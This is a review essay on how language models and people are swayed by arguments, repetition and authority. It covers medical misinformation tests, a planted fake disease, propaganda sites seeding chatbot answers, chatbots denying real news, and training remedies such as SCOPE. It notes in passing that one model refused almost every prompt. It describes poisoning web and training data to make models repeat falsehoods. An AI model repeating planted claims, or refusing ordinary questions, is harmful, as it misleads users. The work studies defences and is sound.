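Repeating a statement gives no reason to believe it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how people and models respond when they are given reasons. The study used 100 common-sense questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, each with the accepted answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People and 17 models then rated how plausible each answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The arguments pointed out circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, such as the fact that people often share a bedroom, but gave no new facts about the situation in the question.

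The table shows how far each kind of argument moved the average rating, with the two sets of questions combined.

| Argument shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Accepted | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| For | Wrong | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Against | Accepted | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Both | Accepted | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.34 |
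| Both | Wrong | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.26 |

Arguments mostly moved people's and models' ratings in the same direction, and arguments against an accepted answer had the largest effect on both. The clearest difference, in the first row, is that an argument for the accepted answer made people rate it *less* plausible but made models rate it more plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others not to argue for the obvious. If somebody argues that a glass might break when it falls, a listener may wonder whether there is some doubt about it.

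This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, who may have used the top of the scale more freely. Asking the new participants to rate some answers without an argument would have settled this. The OpenAI models' stronger reactions may also reflect a preference for GPT-4o's writing.

An argument's length had almost no relationship to how much it persuaded either people or models. These arguments were all short and relevant, so this doesn't contradict the experiments in which long, irrelevant filler changed models' answers.

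Palta and colleagues also report a strong "anchoring effect" of the first rating, but their numbers suggest the reverse. In most cases, for each extra point in the first rating, the later change was about half a point lower. Two answers that started two points apart would therefore end up about one point apart. If people and models had been anchored to their first impressions, most of the original gap would have remained.

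### The same outcome for different reasons

A model and a person may both rate a repeated claim as truer, but for different reasons. The usual explanation for people is that repeated claims feel easier to process, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of that feeling. People read familiar sentences faster, but a standard model performs the same sequence of calculations on each token whether the sentence is new or repeated. The closest counterpart is probably predictability, because a model assigns higher probabilities to the words of a sentence that has already appeared in its context. But none of the studies here shows that models treat predictable text as true. Researchers could test this by making a false statement more predictable without repeating it, much as psychologists made statements easier to read by changing their color.

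People and models differ even more in memory. After a week, a person only partly remembers a headline and may have forgotten where it came from, which is why the sleeper effect is at least possible. When a model reads a claim and answers in the same context, the exact text of the claim and its source is still there. In a new conversation, neither remains unless someone puts the text back or trains the model on it. Griffin and colleagues therefore couldn't simply retest GPT-3 later. They had to write a second prompt that listed the statements from the first and the ratings GPT-3 had given them. Ordinary tests of the illusory truth effect don't show people their earlier answers.

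Training a model on a claim has a lasting effect, so it resembles human memory more than putting the claim in a prompt does. Griffin and colleagues considered this method but thought it was closer to learning facts at school than to glancing at a headline. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to plant each falsehood, so their experiments don't show what one exposure would do.

Even when people and models take identical tests, their behavior alone can't show what caused it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CogBias* about human-like biases in models, which might come from a stable internal process or just from sensitivity to a prompt's wording. To show that people and models share a cause, researchers would have to change the supposed cause and see both respond. The table compares the human and model evidence on five features with that standard in mind.

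| Feature | People | Models | Is the likeness in outcome only, or also in cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Repetition does little for highly implausible claims | In ClashEval, models adopted answers less often the further they were from their own, but models often accept absurd claims as premises | Partly in outcome. Both may compare a claim with what they know, but no experiment has tested for a shared cause |
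| Detail | Trivial details make a witness more credible | Describing a method makes a source more credible, but no test isolates exact details | Not established even in outcome |
| Authority | Trusted sources shifted opinion in 23% of cases and distrusted ones in 7% | A "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of right answers in seven of eight models | In outcome. Both may have learned that credible sources are usually right, but this is untested in models |
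| Repetition | Raises truth ratings by about 0.37 standard deviations | Repeated tables beat a government agency's in 13 models, but truth ratings rose substantially in only two of four others | In outcome for some models. There is no evidence that ease of processing is the cause |
| Prior knowledge | Weakens the effect of repetition without removing it | More confident models switch less often, but many still switch | In outcome. How knowledge competes with a claim is disputed in people and unclear in models |

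## Does this happen outside the laboratory?

Most experiments on persuasion add one artificial sentence to a question with a known answer and give the model nothing else to consult. Outside the laboratory, a model may read pages of a hospital record in which almost every line is correct. A chatbot with web access may find ten pages about a rumor or only one, and sometimes it doesn't search at all. The evidence from these settings is patchy and consists mainly of one very large medical test, a hoax, several audits by journalists and fact-checkers, and some cases in which chatbots denied real events.

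### False advice in hospital notes

Omar, Sorin and colleagues published the medical test in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, including GPT-4o, versions of Llama and Gemma, and several models trained for medicine. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press statement from Mount Sinai, the hospital system that led the work, gives lower figures of nine models and over a million prompts. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* confirms the larger figures.

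The false claims came from three sources. Physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. They also selected health myths from the discussion site Reddit, and the team wrote 300 short clinical cases. The basic prompt asked the model whether the text contained any medically incorrect information.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted false content in 46.1% of altered discharge notes but only 8.9% of Reddit posts. One of the notes advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice.

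Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The comparison doesn't establish that, because the notes contained newly invented advice while the Reddit posts contained myths already in circulation. (Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, wrongly describes the researchers as putting the same false claims into each format.) A model has probably read many rebuttals of a popular myth and none of the cold-milk advice. The false line in a note also sat among correct ones, which made it harder to spot. Style may well have contributed, since patients' claims were also the least persuasive in MedMisBench, but nobody knows how much of the 37-point gap it explains.

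The researchers then presented the claims with one of ten logical fallacies. Without a fallacy, the models accepted 32% of the false claims across all three sets. Saying that many people supported a claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, and most of the other fallacies lowered it too. An endorsement from a senior clinician raised acceptance to 35%, and a warning of serious consequences for anyone who ignored the advice raised it to 34%.

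Ravikiran and Vohra also found that an expert persuaded models more than a majority did. But the three-point increase in Omar's experiment is much smaller than the effect of a "verified source" in Kumar and Chopra's. This is most likely because the models in Omar's experiment had to judge the claim. The models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment were also much harder to persuade when they had to assess an argument. Even the three-point increase is uncertain, because the wording of the prompts differs. In one printed version of the basic prompt, the question is whether the recommendation contains anything incorrect, while in the printed clinician prompt, it is whether the recommendation is correct. That difference alone could change some answers.

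The models differed widely. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the worst model accepted 63.6% of the false statements. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and a medical model called MediPhi accepted none because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. The test may also be easier than ordinary use in one respect, since a doctor who wants a summary of a discharge note doesn't usually ask the model to look for errors first.

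### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they planted two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work that hasn't been peer-reviewed. The name of the papers' lead author translates roughly as "lying loser". The papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated outright that all of it was made up.

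That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, according to Academic Jobs. But in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

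The fake preprints also fooled people. A 2024 paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the disease look more credible to the models. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026. *Nature* reported the story in April, and three days later the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. Several chatbots then began to give correct answers. ChatGPT had already called the disease made-up on one day in March 2026, but a few days later it described it as a "proposed subtype".

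Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how web text gets into training data, but the chatbots probably found the first pages through web search. They were repeating the claim within weeks of the first blog post, and training and releasing a new model usually takes much longer than that. The dates also weaken the argument that the chatbots ignored obvious jokes. The server posted the second paper, whose title mentions an "r-BS design", on 6 May 2024, so the answers from April can't have drawn on it.

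The hoax is a real-world version of the trials in MedCounterFact, in which models had no rival answer. The word didn't exist before the hoax, so no model could already have learned anything about it, and every page that mentioned it called it a disease. The hoax shows that two blog posts and a preprint can be enough to make a chatbot repeat a false claim. We can't estimate a rate from it, because no one has counted the questions that failed to produce the false answer or reported the hoaxes that chatbots didn't pick up.

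### Propaganda sites in chatbots' answers

The best-known audits come from NewsGuard, a company that sells its reliability ratings of news sites. Several concern the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin sites that pose as legitimate news outlets. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) count 6.3 million articles from the network in 2025, repeating 115 false claims.

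NewsGuard also tests chatbots on false news stories in general. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated 18% of the false claims in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that between the 2024 and 2025 tests, developers gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. A chatbot that declines to answer repeats nothing false, so some of the increase from 2024 to 2025 may come from questions that chatbots used to decline rather than from greater gullibility.

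Two other groups got more reassuring results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues gave four chatbots 13 prompts about pro-Kremlin claims, running each prompt four times per chatbot in both Britain and Switzerland. In the latest test, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to ask chatbots a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran.

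| Data from | Auditor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, four chatbots | 5% of answers supported the false claim |
| August 2025 | NewsGuard | False news claims, ten chatbots | 35% repeated the claim |
| January 2026 | NewsGuard | Ten false news claims, 11 chatbots | Over 28% repeated the claim |
| April 2026 | Marchl and colleagues | Ten pro-Kremlin claims, Claude only | 15% repeated the claim when the prompt resembled a typical user's |
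| July 2026 | NPR | 15 state-backed claims, six chatbots | About 75% debunked the claim |

These rates don't form a trend, because the claims, the prompts and the definition of failure all changed. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The other quarter therefore includes answers that were partly right. Meta AI, for instance, treated an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers as genuine but wrote in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

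Some of the samples are also very small. Marchl and colleagues describe Claude's 15% as part of a sharp deterioration, but that figure comes from three answers out of 20. If we include the prompts that imitated a propagandist, Claude repeated a pro-Kremlin falsehood in five of 30 answers, compared with three of 45 in a May 2025 audit. If nothing had changed, chance would still produce an increase at least that large about one time in six.

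NPR also searched for the same stories on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, a comparison that most audits leave out. It counted a failure when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. By the equivalent standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

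A chatbot can also pass on a site's slant without repeating a specific falsehood. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which 48.2% of 168 election answers cited partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. This fits Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that models on their own barely distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones.

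### Flooding the web or filling a gap?

According to NewsGuard, the Pravda network publishes so much that chatbots are likely to pick up its claims. Researchers call a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots this way "LLM grooming". Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots instead repeat these claims because of data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds the propaganda because little else is there.

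They also criticize NewsGuard's March 2025 report, which found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, used obscure prompts meant to get around safety filters, and sometimes counted a chatbot as repeating a claim when it had flagged the claim as disinformation.

Their own results support the data-void explanation for citations. Of the 416 answers, 34 cited a Pravda site, and none of those 34 were about widely debunked claims. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts, and the other 20 came from prompts that closely matched details found only in Pravda stories.

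But only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support the false claim. Altogether, 21 answers supported a false claim, 17 of them without citing Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The data-void explanation fits Copilot's citations well, but it doesn't explain where Gemini's errors came from, and the study can't rule out that some came from training data.

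The two explanations also overlap. Anyone who invents a story creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has written about something that didn't happen. One false story in Claude's audit said that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying in a river while fleeing the draft, and attributed the figure to Human Rights Watch. Until somebody checks that claim, the only pages about it are those that repeat it. Propagandists can keep such a claim in circulation even when a chatbot avoids their websites. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, it cited the network's posts on a Russian social media platform instead.

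A better test is to ask the same question before and after a reliable page appears. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact did roughly this from February 2026. Its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterwards. The charity lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. Five of those six were earlier errors that persisted. In several of the corrected answers, the chatbot cited the new article.

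That is the best evidence here that one good page can fill a void. However, other outlets may have covered the same stories in the meantime, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that nobody had checked. The companies also had reasonable objections. Full Fact used developer access instead of the consumer apps, and two of the three Gemini models were out of date. Many of the claims concerned pictures or videos, and OpenAI pointed out that the prompts had links to social media posts instead of the files.

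In a working paper, Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools make more errors when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Both explanations predict this, so the finding doesn't show how much each contributes to the errors.

### True news that chatbots rejected

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, the magazine *Wired* asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." Perplexity also rejected the premise and said such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini handled the question correctly, and that ChatGPT suggested sensational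 headlines might have confused the user.

*Wired* attributed the errors to the models' training data, which for ChatGPT ended in September 2024. But when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues convincingly that the main failure was the decision not to search. Web searches take time and cost money, so an automated system decides which questions need one. Perplexity said that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

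Chatbots have also rejected authentic photographs. In July 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of a malnourished child in Gaza. Grok told users that the pictures dated from 2016, and AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* found that people cited its answer to claim they came from Yemen. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* describes a similar case in which Grok's answers led people to identify a girl in Gaza as a Yazidi refugee from 2014. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini and Grok said an authentic photograph of graves for victims of the Minab school strike was taken in Turkey or Indonesia.

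The models may have matched these photographs with the wrong event because famine and disaster pictures often look alike. If so, the errors had nothing to do with a conflict between context and training. Full Fact's trial contains a clearer example of outdated knowledge. Grok corrected an earlier error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then added that he wasn't the mayor.

### Why a recent event can look like a falsehood

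A model's knowledge of the world includes what it has *not* read. If the United States had captured a foreign president in 2019, thousands of pages in the training data would mention it. Their absence is therefore strong evidence that it didn't happen. The strength of that evidence is the ratio

P(no mention in training | event happened) ÷ P(no mention in training | event did not happen)

How strongly a model should doubt an event missing from its training data depends on how likely that absence would be if the event had happened, compared with if it hadn't. For a major event in 2019, this ratio might be 0.001, because someone would almost certainly have written about it. For an event after the training data ended, the ratio is 1, because the data couldn't mention the event whether or not it happened. A model that applies the 0.001 ratio to these later events will confidently deny surprising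 things that did happen.

To avoid this, a model has to know roughly when its training data ends and what today's date is, and models have often been bad at this. *CANDY*, a test of fact-checking in Chinese, found that models acknowledged their cutoff date less than 30% of the time on average, and that they sometimes relied on familiar data instead of a date the user had supplied. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that accuracy dropped sharply on claims about events after the training data ended.

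Even a model that knows its limits should be doubtful at first, because such events are rare. Suppose it gives the capture of a president a probability of 0.1%, and a user is 20 times as likely to ask about it if it happened. The question alone then raises the probability to about 2%. If a search finds three independent news reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, it rises to over 99%. The sensible response to the user's question was therefore to look it up, rather than to say "That didn't happen" as if the 2% were zero.

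The form of a question also doesn't show whether its premise is true. *Wired*'s question correctly assumed that the invasion had happened, while one of NPR's questions falsely assumed that Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries. Every chatbot in NPR's test rejected the monastery claim. But without a search, a chatbot has little to distinguish the two questions, so one trained to reject false premises could easily reject a true one.

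The audits can't detect this problem because they are built around false claims. Claude repeated the fewest false claims in all seven of NewsGuard's audits between March 2025 and February 2026, yet it also got the Maduro question right. One question is very thin evidence, but it shows that a chatbot can resist false claims and still accept true news.

### Which laboratory findings hold up?

The best-supported finding is that models are easiest to mislead when they have learned little about a subject. The invented disease, Copilot's Pravda citations and the corrections after Full Fact's articles all suggest this. Outside the laboratory, though, important information is often missing from the search results as well as from what the model learned.

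The evidence that a claim's source matters is weaker. Models accepted more falsehoods from hospital notes than from Reddit, but the two sources contained different claims. A clinician's endorsement was more persuasive than popularity, but it added only three points. None of these studies found anything like the huge effects of a "verified source" on trivia questions.

The field evidence gives little reason to think that current chatbots routinely accept whatever a user takes for granted. Half of NPR's questions were leading, and the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims overall. Even if they got every neutral question right, they must have debunked at least about half of the claims in the leading questions. However, unlike most models tested in the laboratory, these chatbots could search the web.

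It is still unclear whether repetition makes a false claim more persuasive outside the laboratory. The Pravda network repeats its claims on an enormous scale, but no audit has varied the number of copies while keeping the number of reliable pages the same. Nobody has tested in the field how precise details, length or the placement of a claim affect a model.

In the laboratory, true documents usually correct a model's errors, and there is some evidence that this happens elsewhere too. ChatGPT accepted the news about Maduro once it searched. In most of the documented denials, the chatbot rejected a user's statement or a picture. None clearly shows a chatbot retrieving an accurate news report and then rejecting it because of its training.

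Researchers don't know how often any of this happens to ordinary users. Auditors choose questions that are likely to cause trouble, and only the companies can see what people ask. Alyukov and colleagues have called on the companies to publish aggregated data.

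## How can models be taught to trust context by the right amount?

A model that ignored its context would get a perfect score on most of the experiments described so far, because most of them add only false claims. But it would be useless for questions about today's news or a company's own files. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on its own and receives documents that are right 90% of the time. If it ignores the documents, its flip rate is zero and its accuracy stays at 70%. If it copies every document, it abandons a correct answer whenever a false document contradicts it, but its accuracy rises to 90%.

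A model that used the true documents and rejected the false ones would be more accurate than a model that always trusted documents or one that always ignored them. It would be wrong only when its own answer and the document were both wrong, so its accuracy would be 97% if those errors were independent. To show that a remedy improves this selective trust, researchers have to test it on true claims as well as false ones.

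### Remedies that need no training

The easiest remedy is to warn the model. On 600 MedMisBench questions, Zhou and colleagues warned models that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading, and told them to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. The flip rate fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B, so most of the flips remained.

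When the prompt contained a sentence for every option, including a true one, all three models were more accurate with the warning than without it, so the warning didn't simply make them discount everything in the prompt. Claude's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.5%. With the warning but no added sentences, it scored only 76.7%, so it must still have been using the true sentence. On questions with no added sentences, however, the warning lowered Gemini's accuracy from 85.3% to 81.5%, perhaps because Gemini began to discount facts in the question itself.

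A model can also look for its own evidence. Zhou and colleagues gave two Gemini models a search tool for questions from HLE, a set of very hard expert-level questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1%, while that of the weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell only from 78.3% to 40.7%.

The percentages fit a set of 93 questions, on which Pro flipped 22 of 27 right answers without search and 5 of 31 with it. The drop is too large to be chance, but the rates are rough because the samples are small. Although HLE is public, the models can't have found the answers online often, because when the false claim was absent, search raised Pro's accuracy only from 29.0% to 33.3%.

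Wan and colleagues tried a different approach on the invented news in MisBelief. Its fabricated evidence is hard to disprove, so they had a second model, the analyst, explain what the evidence was meant to make readers believe. They put this explanation before the evidence as a warning. With GPT-4.1 as the analyst, belief in the false claims fell by 31.8% on average. GPT-5's rating of the subtle distortions, for example, fell from 3.91 to 2.81 out of 5. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have helped it. With Qwen2.5-72B as the analyst, belief fell by only 11.0% on average.

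A serious problem with this remedy is that the analyst was instructed to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true, which honest evidence for a true claim also does. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5 could identify the intent behind about 99% of the evidence, but "intent" there meant only that the evidence supported the claim. All the claims in the test were false, so attaching a warning to every document might have worked nearly as well.

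The analyst sometimes offered ordinary fact-checking as well as suspicion. In one example, the evidence described an X-ray of a portrait that supposedly showed Bonnie Prince Charlie as a woman, and the warning pointed out that no credible scholarship supported this. Such fact-checking could work selectively, but nobody has measured how much of the effect came from it.

### One question, four contexts

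*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) presents a test and a training method for selective trust. The test, MIST, has 1,000 questions, mostly from existing sets of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. Each question has four versions that differ only in the added context.

One question asks which pack of a product is the best value: 8 for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. The clean version adds no context. In the misleading version, a solutions PDF marks the 3-pack as the answer, and in the correct-context version it marks the 24-pack. In the irrelevant version, the PDF is a draft with no entry for this question.

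The best models at the time still flipped fairly often, at rates of 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 never gave up a right answer because of a user's stated belief, but it did so 18.3% of the time for an answer key and 25.5% of the time for a retrieved document. It flipped on 0.7% of questions with numerical answers and 26.4% of yes-or-no questions. Different questions came with different sources, so the effects of source and question type can't be fully separated. Still, the results fit the earlier evidence that newer models resist users better than they resist documents, and it makes sense that a model is harder to mislead when it can redo the calculation.

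The training method, SCOPE, starts by finding questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when given misleading context. To find them, the researchers had the model answer 5,000 questions that weren't in MIST, both with and without the misleading context. The wrong response, including its reasoning, became the *rejected* response. The *preferred* response was usually the model's own correct answer to the question without the misleading context. If the model had no usable correct answer, the researchers gave it a private note to help it reach one, then left the note out of the training prompt.

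They then attached the same two responses to all four versions of each question, which produced four training examples per question. They used 1,393 questions for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The training itself used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes a model more likely to write one response and less likely to write another. It scores each response by how much more likely it has become since training started:

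score(response) = β × ln[P(response | prompt) now ÷ P(response | prompt) at the start]

loss = −ln σ(score(preferred) − score(rejected))

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. At the start, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the scores become 0.23 and −0.23, and the loss falls to 0.49. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

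SCOPE's full loss averages the four conditions:

total loss = 0.25 × misleading + 0.25 × clean + 0.25 × correct context + 0.25 × irrelevant context

The balance between misleading and correct hints matters because a model can lower its loss on misleading examples either by working out that the hint is wrong or by learning to disagree with hints in general. Examples with correct hints penalize the second approach, because a model that disagrees with a correct hint gets the answer wrong.

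### What the training did

Sun and colleagues compared SCOPE with four alternatives: a warning in the prompt, training on only the preferred responses, DPO on only the misleading examples, and self-distillation, which trains a model on responses it writes during training. The first four columns of results show accuracy in each condition.

| Model and method | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | Irrelevant | Flip rate |
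|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Warning | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| Preferred responses only | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
| Misleading examples only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.2% | 80.3% | 95.9% | 91.2% | 20.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
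| Warning | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Preferred responses only | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| Misleading examples only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| Self-distillation | 63.0% | 51.7% | 73.7% | 63.7% | 34.1% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

SCOPE cut the flip rate by about half on Qwen3-4B and a third on Llama-3.2-3B. The warning needed no training and did surprisingly well, coming within 2.0 points of SCOPE's flip rate on Qwen and 1.0 on Llama. The margin of error on each rate is more than a point. SCOPE's main advantage is that it didn't lower accuracy in the other three conditions, while the warning lowered it by one or two points in some of them.

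The best evidence that one-sided training can do harm comes from training on misleading examples alone. Llama trained this way scored 63.3% with a misleading hint but only 56.4% with a correct one, apparently because it had learned to contradict hints. Qwen didn't learn to do this, perhaps because it could answer nearly all the questions anyway, though its accuracy on clean questions fell by 2.8 points.

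Removing parts of the method from Qwen's training had smaller effects. Without the correct-context examples, the flip rate was slightly lower than with the full method, at 15.7%, but accuracy with correct context fell from 98.1% to 96.6%, a loss that flip rates alone would not show. Replacing the matched examples with unmatched ones did more damage, raising the flip rate to 23.6%.

The evidence that SCOPE transfers to other tests is weaker than the paper suggests. Each of the three outside tests had 300 questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The one large gain was on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, where Llama's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 90.7%, but training on misleading examples alone raised it to 90.0%. On a test of sycophancy, the rate at which models followed the user's bias stayed at 18.0% for Qwen and went from 14.3% to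 14.0% for Llama after training.

Both trained models are also small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single training run. GPT-5.5, which did not have this training, had a lower flip rate than either of them. Whether SCOPE would help a model of that size is unknown.

### Trust or independence?

In all four conditions of SCOPE's training examples, the preferred response is the same correct answer, which the model usually wrote without seeing any context. A model could therefore satisfy every preference while ignoring its context completely. This leaves it unclear whether SCOPE taught the models when to trust context or just to rely on their own knowledge.

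SCOPE training seems to make models less vulnerable to misleading hints without teaching them to ignore hints altogether. The damage from a misleading hint fell from 15.1 points to 8.9 for Llama and from 32.0 to 14.3 for Qwen. A model that ignored hints would do no better with a correct hint than with none, but a correct hint still raised Llama's accuracy by 8.0 points after training, compared with 9.0 before. Llama also had slightly less room to improve after training, because it got more questions right unaided. As a share of the possible improvement, the gain from a correct hint was 30% before training and 29% after for Llama, and 65% and 62% for Qwen.

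The models therefore kept nearly all the benefit of good hints and avoided much of the harm from bad ones, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore all hints. But this doesn't show that they learned to judge hints, because the same pattern would appear if they had learned to keep their own answer when they had one and take a hint when they didn't. That rule works well on MIST because its questions mostly contain everything needed to answer them.

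It would work less well where the model has a confident answer that is wrong. Very little of Qwen's training covered such cases. Only 82 of its 1,393 questions needed the private note, which means the model had a usable correct answer of its own for the rest. The share was much higher for Llama, at 887 of 2,360, so its training probably included more questions on which the context knew better. (It may also have taught Llama to solve some new problems, which would help to explain why its clean accuracy rose.)

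A direct test would be to take questions the model confidently gets wrong, then give it the correct answer as a hint on some and a wrong answer other than its own on others. A model that had learned to judge hints would accept the correct ones more often. Sun and colleagues report overall accuracy with correct hints but don't report it separately for these questions.

### Accepting good arguments

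In an earlier paper, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to accept correction as well as resist misinformation. They had two small models argue about trivia questions. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies, some arguing by logic or emotion and others giving in or holding firm, which produced a branching tree of possible conversations.

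Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it:

score(reply) = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, + the sum of the scores of all replies to it

A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore score well without containing an answer, if it led to right answers later. The researchers trained three versions of Llama-3.1-70B on preferences between pairs of alternative replies. One was trained only on examples of justified acceptance, one only on examples of justified resistance, and one on an equal mixture.

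| Training | Adopted misinformation | Right before / after "Are you sure?" | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% / 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Acceptance only | 85.8% | 65.2% / 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resistance only | 15.1% | 43.9% / 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% / 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The first column uses questions from Xu and colleagues' study of persistent users and contains only false claims. Resistance-only training easily beats the other three methods there, so it would look like the best method if tested only on misinformation. In the second column, challenging the model hardly changed its accuracy, but that accuracy was only 44%, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. When somebody corrected the model's mistakes, it accepted the right answer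 13.7% of the time.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied how a balanced model decides whether to switch answers, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They correctly predicted its choice 95.9% of the time using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the other one. Including how confident each speaker sounded barely improved the predictions.

Comparing the two answers is sensible and close to what Bayes' rule requires when every source is equally good. But it also makes the model easiest to fool with a plausible falsehood. We would expect a model that judges claims this way to accept 45 mg of olanzapine, as GPT-4o did. The training couldn't have taught the model much about sources, because the only sources were two chatbots discussing trivia.

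### Rewarding the right answer

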